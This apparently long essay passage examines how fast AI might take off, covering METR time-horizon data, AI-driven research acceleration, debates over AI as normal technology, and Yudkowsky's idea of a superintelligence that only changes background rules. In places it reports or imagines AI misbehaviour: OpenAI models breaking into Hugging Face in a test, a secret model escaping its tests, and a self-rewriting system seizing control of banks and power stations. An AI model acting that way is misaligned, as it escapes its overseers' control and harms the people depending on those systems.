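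It is difficult to turn these cases into odds for AI. The team found large jumps in 32% of the trends it studied, but it looked at many of them because someone had suggested that they contained jumps, so that figure is at best an upper limit. The rate also depends on whether it is measured by years or by data points. Large jumps came about once in every thousand years of a trend, or about a 1% chance in a given decade. But they also made up 1.4% of new data points, and at that rate a field that produced a new data point every month would have about a 16% chance of a large jump each year. Neither figure is the chance that a jump would come just as machines passed the human level, which is a much narrower prediction.

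The study's most useful finding for AI may be that sharp changes in the rate of progress often coincided with jumps. This happened in fourteen of the fifteen trends that had such changes. The brightest artificial light, for instance, improved by about half a percent a year until the 1940s, then by an average of 90% a year for 65 years. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump is often the start of a faster trend, and anyone watching AI should look for changes in the rate of progress as well as for jumps.

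### Has the AI trend bent upwards?

The study included only two AI trends, image recognition and chess, and neither had a substantial jump. Much better data have appeared since. METR, a non-profit, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do most of its software tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to an AI model's successes and failures to find the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this "time horizon" measures difficulty, and that the AI usually works several times faster than a person.

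Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these figures:

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon doubled about every 6.3 months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every 3.4 months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6. In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Hamza Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Growth has therefore sped up from less than fourfold a year to about tenfold.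 The acceleration seems to have come in 2024 or 2025, with no clear sign of another in 2026.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who now works at METR, forecast the time horizon that AI would reach by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that the long-run trend pointed to just under 20 hours. Cotra guessed 24 hours, to allow for a recent speed-up, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too low. A working week is about 40 hours, so progress has ended up near the top of Cotra's range. Forecasts that extrapolated the older trend were too low by a factor of two, which is a large error for a forecast but amounts to only a small discontinuity in progress.

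AI is improving too fast for the thresholds that AI Impacts used. At tenfold growth a year, a jump worth ten years of progress would multiply the time horizon by ten billion. Even a jump worth one year would take AI from a week's work to ten weeks' work in a single release, which would presumably alarm everyone.

METR might have had trouble detecting a jump of that size. Its 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide, from about 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the hardest tasks. At the current pace, going from 5 to 66 hours would take about 13 months. By May 2026 METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable, so it needed longer tasks.

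Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is a broader measure that combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the result of an 11-week investigation at the company, used Anthropic's own version of the index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

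Ben Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this gap may exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also allows that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration would be a return to normal.

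Even on one index, a one-time jump can be hard to tell apart from a change in slope. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos, released in 2026, with the same slope before and after. He thinks the company's unreleased models rule this out because they continue on the steeper line. However, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos was close to the existing trend on Epoch's broader index.

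Marcus also complains that succeeding half the time is a low bar. On METR's tasks, the horizon for 80% success has grown at a similar rate to the horizon for 50%, but the higher bar may matter more in real work. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that from June to October 2026, the length of internal tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than in extrapolations of METR's chart.

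OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates for agents doing the company's own research tasks:

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. The task length they could manage at a modest success rate had therefore roughly doubled at least once in seven months. A rough extrapolation from these figures suggests a doubling time of three to four months, similar to METR's. But agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks at about the time METR was measuring a horizon of a week. Naam's finding is compatible with this if agents have improved faster at sometimes finishing long tasks than at reliably finishing short ones.

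The problem of scale that Ord raised about chess ratings underlies all these disputes. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that it affects every measure of AI ability, since a five-point gain on a benchmark might reflect a tiny improvement at one level and an enormous one at another. The data can still show that new models are better than old ones. Hours of human work are at least a unit that people understand, and they have some connection to what AI could do in the economy.

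### How smooth improvement can produce a sudden score

ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive environments, has produced the most sudden-looking result of 2026. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, people could solve every environment and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November the foundation verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% with the standard setup, so almost 30 points came from the software around the model.

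A graph of these scores looks like a cliff, but steady improvement can produce one. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the task in only about 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step it finishes about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. Here is what happens if its error rate keeps halving:

| Errors per step | Success on 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
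|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 2.5% | 8% | 27 steps |
| 1.25% | 28% | 55 steps |
| 0.63% | 53% | 111 steps |
| 0.31% | 73% | 221 steps |
| 0.16% | 86% | 443 steps |

If each halving took four months, then within a year the system would go from almost certain failure to succeeding more often than not. The length of task it could complete with a 50% success rate would double every four months, roughly as METR's time horizon has. The same progress can therefore look like a steady exponential on a chart of task length and a sudden jump on a chart of success rate.

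Real systems are more complicated than this example, because an agent that notices its mistakes can recover from them, and one misunderstanding may spoil many steps at once. The example also can't prove that ability rose smoothly on ARC-AGI-3, because a real leap between two models could have produced the same scores. To find out, researchers would need results from the models released in between and a measure of how often each one made mistakes during the tasks.

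The sudden change is real even though the error rate is smooth. Someone who needs all 100 steps done gets almost nothing from a system that succeeds 0.6% of the time and a great deal from one that succeeds 86% of the time. As with the aeroplanes of 1919, people could have seen the change coming if they had been measuring the right thing.

### Has AI sped up AI research?

Anthropic estimated that AI was doing 26% of its research and development by August 2026, but a large share of the work needn't mean much faster progress. To estimate the speed of progress, METR staff interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were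 1.3 or 3 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't why Anthropic's models are improving faster. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, which would mean that without AI's help Anthropic would now be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate. It thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster.

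Anthropic's researchers perceive much more than a doubling. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treats this as very weak evidence. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

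These numbers could all be roughly right. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. The remaining work is probably harder to automate. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

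Judgement seems to be another weak point. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its November update, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say by how much.

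An earlier METR experiment tested AI's research ability more directly. Volunteers had spent about two years competing to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while METR estimated that human work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1%. The test was very hard because people had already made the easier improvements. Newer models have also since replaced both systems. Still, the experiment shows that AI can help researchers a great deal even if it does poorly when it works alone.

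Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without human help, less than a year away. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation and it isn't confident in its conclusion. One doubling of speed is consistent with several of the curves in the theoretical models. It could equally be the first in a series of doublings, each arriving sooner than the last, or a one-off gain from automating the easiest work. Telling these apart would take several more measurements of the speed itself.

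### Measuring beyond the human level

Most of these measures also stop working beyond the limits of human ability, where the disagreement about takeoff begins. METR measures a task by how long a person needs for it, so a task that nobody could finish has no length. Even for tasks people can finish, METR has to estimate how long the longest ones would take. People can solve everything in ARC-AGI-3, so a score of 100% wouldn't show whether a system is slightly or vastly better than a person at such problems. An index that combines benchmarks can keep rising only if someone keeps writing harder questions and knows the answers.

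Chess doesn't have this problem, because programs can play each other. Grace found progress there so smooth that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stood out. Computers had passed the world champion about a decade earlier, and the curve has no break at the human level. So machines can go from worse than any expert to better than all of them without a jump, at least in a narrow field with a clear measure of success. But people wrote those chess programs, and playing better chess didn't make a program better at writing its successor. The chess record can't show what happens when machines pass the human level at AI research.

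## Could the change look gradual to the people living through it?

Even if machines' abilities jumped, daily life might still change gradually. In the 1998 debate about Vinge's singularity, the philosopher Max More doubted that superintelligence would come suddenly, but he thought its effects would be continuous even if it did, because a brilliant mind can't change much by thinking alone. It needs money, it needs people, companies and other machines to carry out its plans, and it has to run experiments and wait for the results.

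More's evidence came from office computers. Companies had used them for decades, but he saw clear productivity gains only in the few years before he wrote, once companies had reorganised their work around them. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which a superintelligence would speed up the whole economy while mostly working at the pace of the slower organisations around it.

Suppose a new railway takes ten years: two for design, three for permits and buying land, and five for construction. If a superintelligence finished the design in an afternoon, the railway would open after eight years. If it also halved the construction time, the railway would open after five and a half years, a little over half the original time, even though design was thousands of times faster.

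More thought that one superintelligence would have little effect, but that millions would have much more. This is less reassuring now than it was in 1998, because today's AI is software, and a company with one superintelligent system could run as many copies as its chips allowed. He also made an exception for a world that already had advanced robotics and molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machinery that builds objects by placing atoms or molecules precisely. Bostrom, in the same debate, thought that a superintelligence should be able to develop such nanotechnology quickly by itself. More's argument is therefore strongest for the period in which a superintelligence still depends on people for physical work, and nobody knows how long that period would last.

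### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave this argument its best-known modern form in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They trace AI's path through invention (a new method), innovation (a product that uses it), adoption (a decision to use the product) and diffusion (the spread of that use, as firms, laws and habits change to suit it). Laboratories can speed up the start of this path but have much less control over the rest.

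Electricity is their main precedent. Its productivity benefits took nearly 40 years to appear after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric power. The large gains came only after they rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Learning from mistakes also takes longer outside the laboratory. AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours of playing against itself, because losing a practice game does no harm. Developers of driverless cars repeat a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and improving the software, but safety limits how quickly they can expand each round, and the process took more than two decades.

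The number of people who use AI can be a misleading measure of its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points, or about a quarter of an hour for each hour of use. These figures predate AI agents that could do a day's work, and use has probably become much heavier since.

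How gradual the effects would feel depends on how long the technology takes to spread. Suppose the share of firms using a new technology follows the usual S-shaped curve. If the share takes 30 years to rise from 1% to 99%, it rises by less than 8 percentage points even in the fastest year. If it takes three years, it rises by more than 6 points a month at its fastest. Adoption is smooth in both cases, but workers have most of a career to adjust only in the slower one.

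In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan applied the framework to software engineering, which has adopted AI faster than most fields. He estimates that coding and debugging were about a third of the job. Engineers also have to decide what to build, test it, maintain it and take responsibility for the result. If AI made coding and debugging instantaneous and left everything else unchanged, engineers would be only 1.5 times as productive.

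Unreliability slows adoption too. If an agent that scores 70% on a benchmark succeeds at the same 70% of tasks every time, a company can safely hand those tasks over. If it instead fails unpredictably at any task 30% of the time, someone has to check everything. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that their accuracy rose sharply while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

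### Would self-improvement remove the delays?

Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect AI to advance much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin repeatedly improving itself. The group thinks this will eventually produce models so capable that today's estimates of what AI can't do will be irrelevant.

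Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces the disagreement to different views of where progress happens. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, a company develops superintelligence in a relatively isolated laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think progress comes from repeated exchanges between research and real-world use, so each advance has to wait until people have used the previous one.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered Alexander in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They argued that self-improvement changes only an AI's technical design, while the main bottlenecks lie outside that design. But they added in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. In 2026 Narayanan made this condition more prominent, calling the framework correct "unless and until" there is some future discontinuity.

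That is a large concession, because self-improvement no longer looks remote. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI researchers were nowhere close to it. A year later AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 458* that people might soon build an AI able to develop its own successor. He thought this would "utterly transform the economy".

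Narayanan still denies that anything a company achieves in the lab could suddenly put everyone out of work. He points out that "recursive self-improvement" could mean anything from automatic tuning to replacing every AI researcher in the world. He expects it to help most with qualities that a computer can check, such as speed, and less with creativity. In July 2026 he also doubted that language models were anywhere near making the surprising connections behind great discoveries. In November an Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased version of Claude. The proof is strong evidence against his view of AI's abilities, but it doesn't test whether companies and governments can change quickly.

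Another reply, *AI is not normal technology* (2026), grants that the early effects will be slow but objects that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies, as Narayanan and Kapoor conclude. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that people moved to mental work when machines replaced muscle power, but that it's unclear where they would go if machines replaced brain power as well. A capable AI could also help managers reorganise their workplaces, which electric motors couldn't do, so 40 years may be a poor guide.

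The most serious difficulty is that some effects don't require adoption. A hospital has to approve a new system before using it, but a hacker doesn't need the victim's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. But OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test in July 2026. Delays in adoption give people time to adjust only to changes that need their cooperation.

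### Could people get used to a singularity?

People might also adjust so quickly that enormous changes felt ordinary. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the takeoff had started and was much less weird than it seemed it should be. He said "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the minimum everyone expects. For example, he wrote, people who were amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph quickly began wondering when it could write a novel.

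Altman expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he thought that in the 2030s people would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He compared progress to a curve that looks vertical looking ahead and flat looking back, but is smooth throughout.

Exponential growth looks the same from every point on the curve. If AI improves tenfold a year, it is always ten times as good as it was a year earlier, so there is no special moment at which life should suddenly feel different. But people don't speed up along with AI. At the recent pace, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about a hundredfold during a two-year training course, from a working week to roughly two working years. AI could learn to do a profession while students are still training for it.

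Altman predicted that AI would probably start to produce new insights in 2026, and it has. In July 2026 he went further in a podcast interview, saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the analyst Brian Jackson, who disagreed because AI was not yet setting its own goals or sustaining itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez also notices a problem with Altman's version. If the singularity can begin while daily life still seems normal, people could treat any new ability as a sign that it has arrived.

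This makes the claim hard to test, because Altman's account would lead people to expect an uneventful year, but a year of scientific breakthroughs would fit it just as well. His use of "singularity" is also looser than any of the three meanings Bostrom distinguished in 1998.

The claim would be more informative with a measure of disruption, such as how many people change occupation each year or whether banks still offer 30-year mortgages. If lenders stopped offering them because nobody could predict what a salary or a house would be worth in ten years, ordinary people would have lost much of their ability to plan, however calm they felt.

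### Mowshowitz's objections

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* (2025), thinks Altman mistook the lack of upheaval so far for evidence that there would be none. Mowshowitz expects the world to become strange once someone builds a superintelligence, even if it stays normal when they are close to building one. He is also impatient with people who say that the singularity hasn't hurt anyone yet, since that has no bearing on what it will do when it comes.

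Probability theory supports him. Suppose someone gives equal odds to a gentle singularity and an abrupt one, and thinks a normal-looking 2025 was 95% likely under the gentle view and 90% likely under the abrupt one. Seeing a normal year should raise their confidence in the gentle view only from 50% to about 51%.

He also objects that Altman set a very low bar for the 2030s. People loved their families and swam in lakes in 1000 BC too, so Altman is predicting little more than that people will be alive. He also doubts that people had really got used to AI by 2025. He thinks they mostly ignored it because they were busy, and he himself hadn't found time to learn everything the latest models could do. If so, people were calm partly because nobody was using some of AI's abilities yet, and that calm could end without any further progress in AI.

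Mowshowitz's strongest objection is that people can't adapt to something that kills them or takes the resources they need to survive. Workers adapted to the Industrial Revolution by finding new jobs, but a superintelligence could do the new jobs too. His small example is chess, where a person and a computer working together could still beat a computer alone for a while after computers overtook people, until the person no longer added anything.

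Altman has since shown less confidence that things will go smoothly by themselves. He ended his 2025 essay hoping that humanity would scale "uneventfully through superintelligence". Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous They Can't Control* (2026) reproduces a November 2026 post in which he hoped AI developers could agree to common limits, which he thought would help ensure safety and control.

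### Observers inside and outside

An accelerating society might look completely different to different observers. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter distinguishes insiders, who are software minds living in a simulated world, from outsiders, who are ordinary people whose brains run at the usual speed.

If faster computers speed up the insiders and their surroundings equally, the insiders' thoughts, conversations and clocks all keep pace with one another. They can notice the change only if they can see the outside world, which seems to slow down.

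Suppose the insiders need two years of their own time to double the speed of their computers. The first doubling also takes two years outside, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Ten doublings take the insiders 20 years, during which their technology improves at a constant pace, but only about a day and a half less than four years pass outside.

At first the outsiders could record what the insiders were doing and replay it slowly. But once the insiders ran a thousand times faster than people, one day of their activity would take nearly three years to watch. Eventually the outsiders could measure only crude physical properties. Hutter thinks they might no longer recognise what they saw as intelligence, partly because perfectly compressed information looks exactly like random noise. An intelligence explosion might therefore happen without anyone, inside or outside, observing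 it as one.

Whether the outsiders could ignore the explosion depends on where the growth comes from. In what Hutter calls an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes an ever more efficient computer. From a safe distance, this might be just an interesting physical process, and life around it could go on. In an outward explosion, the insiders turn more and more matter into computers, so the outsiders have to compete with them for resources and probably lose. Even if an outward explosion began smoothly, with one more data centre each month, it could still leave people with nowhere to live.

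Real people would be somewhere between Hutter's two groups. AI might make their work many times faster, but children would still take years to grow up, and governments would still wait for elections. Altman expects some people to "plug in" through brain-computer links and thinks this merging would happen slowly. Hutter agrees that it could be gradual. But only the artificial part of such a mind could keep accelerating, so the biological brain would eventually become unnecessary. Someone might find every step manageable and still end up as a kind of mind they would have refused to become at the start.

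### When smooth progress arrives as a shock

The reverse can happen too, when ability improves smoothly but the public gets the results all at once. Laws are one possible cause. Narayanan says regulation often forbids productive uses of AI that are already possible, in many cases for good reasons. Suppose a banned product improves by 30% a year, and legislators lift the ban after eight years. Customers would go overnight from having nothing to having a product about eight times as good as the one legislators banned. The shock would be smaller if buyers still had to train staff or build new equipment.

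Companies can have the same effect by not releasing their best models. On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some employees wanted to stop training new models, and staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only.

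If AI keeps improving about tenfold a year, as it recently has on METR's measure of task length, a company that holds back its newest models for six months will have one about three times as capable as the one the public knows. With a two-year delay, it would be about a hundred times as capable. The company's researchers could have watched every small step, but everyone else would see a sudden jump when the model was released.

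The Axios report surprised people outside the companies. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* says that Democratic Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees, and that Democratic Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to put off action until the following year. The commentator Andrew Curran, by contrast, wrote that attitudes among the lab staff he knew had begun to shift in June. If he's right, the staff had about five months to get used to something the public learned in a day.

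Companies could make the change less abrupt by letting some people use a model early. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that one option is to offer the strongest systems only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. The public would see some of the results, such as new proofs, before getting the model itself. Even a model kept secret can escape its tests or change the company that uses it, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

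Immediate release causes a different kind of stress. In the 1990s, computers were expensive and the internet was slow, so people had years to learn about the internet before they used it much. Now a new AI feature can reach everyone on launch day, and each person has to decide whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor at first dismissed the feeling of being overwhelmed as a bias, but later decided that immediate release was a real reason for it. People can feel that AI is changing everything at once even though most of them have barely changed what they do. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

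The table gives an invented example of each way in which ability and effects could combine:

| | Effects spread gradually | Effects arrive suddenly |
|---|---|---|
| **Ability jumps** | A laboratory's system learns overnight to design houses that cost half as much to build. Cities replace 2% of their houses a year, so after 25 years half of all households are still in old ones. | A system rewrites itself over a weekend and becomes superintelligent. By Friday it controls the computers that banks, power stations and armies depend on, although none of them chose to adopt it. |
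| **Ability rises smoothly** | Translation software gets slightly better every year. Publishers use it for manuals, then for news and finally for novels, and over a generation translators become editors. | Driverless lorries get slightly safer every month for ten years while the law keeps them off motorways. The law changes in January, and by Christmas half the drivers have lost their jobs. |

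## What would it mean to change only the background rules?

The clearest description of a superintelligence that changes only the background rules comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had earlier argued that such a superintelligence was impossible. In the 1998 debate about Vinge's singularity, he wrote that human civilisation wouldn't survive superintelligence. He thought it was a mistake to ask how the singularity would alter our world, because the question assumes that most of our world would still be there.

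Yudkowsky argued that people's idea of normal life rests on evolution, the behavior of large objects, and conflicts between mortal beings who compete for limited resources. He expected all three to go. A superintelligence could redesign the bodies and minds that evolution had produced. It could also put matter to better use, for example by doing calculations with the septillions of particles in a basketball, which in flight only trace one simple curve. Conflict might disappear if resources stopped being scarce or if only one mind remained.

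This shows at most that a superintelligence could remove the foundations of ordinary life, which it would do only if it also preferred a computer to a basketball. In 1998 Yudkowsky thought that moral questions probably had objective answers, which a superintelligence would find and act on, so he saw no need to give it particular values. By 2004 he called his early view of morality a huge blunder. In his later view, the fate of ordinary life depended on what the AI's builders had made it care about, and they could try to make it leave most things alone.

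### Nielsen's Limited AI

The physicist Michael Nielsen, who took part in the same debate, doubted that a superintelligence would take over everything. He distinguished "Dominant AI", which seizes control of every area where people care about being in charge, from "Limited AI", which doesn't. He pointed out that Richard Feynman was a brilliant physicist but never ran for president. Very intelligent beings may lack both the desire and the ability to run other people's lives.

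Nielsen also drew a comparison with bacteria. Humans and bacteria could both be called dominant on Earth, depending on what "dominant" means. A superintelligence might similarly want to dominate some niche that people hardly use. Parts of human life would then go on much as before, with people still in charge of them. People might even use the AI, as they have used the mould that makes penicillin.

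The bacteria comparison offers limited comfort, since people kill bacteria in enormous numbers whenever they become a nuisance. An AI would leave people alone only while the two weren't competing for the same things. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests a slightly safer version, in which AIs care about humanity just enough to prevent its extinction or poor treatment when this takes very few resources. Neither version gives the AI a reason to cure anyone, but the background-rules scenario requires an AI that helps people enormously and then stops intervening.

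### From ageing as fate to ageing as a rule

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed building an AI that would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. In a short passage, Yudkowsky guessed that this AI should choose "a small set of universal background rules" and not try to perfect every detail of individual lives. By rules he meant the apparent behaviour of nature, not legal regulations. One current rule, he wrote, is that people age, become weaker and sicker, slowly lose neurons and die, the exact opposite of what he would prefer. He wanted the new rules to be few enough for people to learn in a reasonable time and clear enough to predict and use.

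A superintelligence couldn't change every background rule. Nielsen noted that even a Dominant AI almost certainly couldn't send signals faster than light. Ageing is different, because no known law of physics requires a body to wear out after 80 years.

Yudkowsky returned to the idea in December 2008, during his debate with Hanson. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions, he imagined a superintelligence that would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and vanish when people no longer needed it. He thought living under these rules would be no more like living under a god than living with ageing and death is now. Hanson replied that many people would see the attempt as an act of war.

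In the same list, Yudkowsky predicted that an AI would improve itself until it neared the limits of its hardware, perhaps within a week, though he thought his argument would still hold if it took two years. He therefore described one of the most abrupt takeoffs and one of the mildest versions of life afterwards.

However, he hoped for the mild part of this scenario rather than predicting it. He expected that, by default, researchers with a shallow understanding of their own system would build an AI whose values drifted and then became permanently fixed. He also did not want programmers to write his scenario into an AI, because it was only his guess about what people would want.

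In its strict form, the scenario requires that the new rules be few and understandable, and that the superintelligence not direct people's lives in any other way.

### Why predictability can be worth more than help

A superintelligence that wanted to help could presumably do far more than change a few rules, so Yudkowsky needed a reason for it to hold back. *Free to Optimize* (2009) gives one, starting with the law. Courts generally follow earlier decisions even when a judge can think of something better. Yudkowsky had found this absurd, since no engineer would treat earlier designs as binding. He changed his mind when he learned the standard reason, that people need to know what a contract will mean before they sign it. Judges provide a predictable environment in which people can improve their own lives.

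A lender that needs to earn 5% on its loans can charge 5% if every borrower repays. If judges take pity on one borrower in ten and cancel the whole debt, it has to charge the rest almost 17%. The rulings help the borrowers in court but together make borrowing much more expensive for everyone else. A commenter on the essay adds that judges whose decisions will bind later courts have a reason to look for a good rule instead of favouring whichever party seems nicer.

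Yudkowsky thinks case-by-case help from a superintelligence could do deeper damage. Even devoted parents can't foresee and arrange every detail of a child's future, but a superintelligence might come close. It could make things turn out well so reliably that nothing a person did would affect the result. Its help could also sap people's motivation, as a hundred-million-dollar trust fund sometimes does. The AI might try to avoid this by pretending it wouldn't step in, but Yudkowsky thinks people want to steer their own lives, not just believe they do.

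He illustrates the problem with money. An AI wants you to have at least $1,000,000 and predicts that you will earn $999,750 by yourself, so it hands you $250. On one view, you have earned 99.975% of the money. But if you had been going to do nothing all your life, the AI would have foreseen that and given you the whole million. A different AI gives you $1,000,000 whatever you are going to do. Your final total, depending on what you earn, is then:

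| You earn | With a top-up to $1,000,000 | With a flat gift of $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

If you earn E, you end up with max(E, 1,000,000) under the top-up and E + 1,000,000 under the flat gift. The top-up works like a 100% tax on your first million, since each extra dollar you earn below that adds nothing to your total, while under the flat gift it adds a full dollar. So the second AI gives you 4,000 times as much as the first but interferes less, because your work still affects how much you have.

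One objection is that the first AI hands over its $250 and leaves, so if you then stopped working, you would end up with only $250. Yudkowsky answers that the AI chose the sum by predicting your effort, and would have given you more if you were the sort of person who would stop.

Suppose the second AI gives you a million dollars because it has calculated that this will leave you with exactly $1,999,750, the figure it wants. The gift and the result are the same as before, but he would, oddly, consider this AI more controlling, because it would have given a different sum to someone with different plans. The extent to which help constrains you depends on what the helper would have done if you had acted differently. A commenter offers a simpler test, which is whether outcomes differ in proportion to differences in what you do.

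Yudkowsky doesn't apply this to everything. He writes that if he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or an AI cured it. Disease is therefore a good candidate for a change in the background rules, because most patients want to be rid of it and don't wish to defeat it themselves.

Yudkowsky's solution was that a superintelligence could give people a world with improved rules, as impersonal as gravity, and otherwise keep out of their affairs. He reasoned that people would pray to anything that resembled a god. But nobody prays for gravity to ignore their aeroplane, because people understand that gravity doesn't adapt itself to individuals, so they learn how it works and build wings. He called this the least poisonous form of help he had been able to think of, and acknowledged that there might be a better one.

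### What counts as a background rule?

Besides being stable and holding for everyone, a background rule has to meet two conditions that these arguments imply. It must be simple enough for ordinary people to understand, and it must take no account of who they are or what they want. Here is how four kinds of help compare:

| | Applies to everyone | Stable | Understandable | Ignores the individual |
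|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending smallpox by vaccination | Yes | Yes, unless the virus returns | Yes | Yes |
| Ending ageing | If everyone gets it | If nobody can withdraw it | Yes | If nobody can be refused |
| Paying everyone the same income | Yes | Until the law changes | Yes | Yes |
| An AI that rescues people one by one | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | No |

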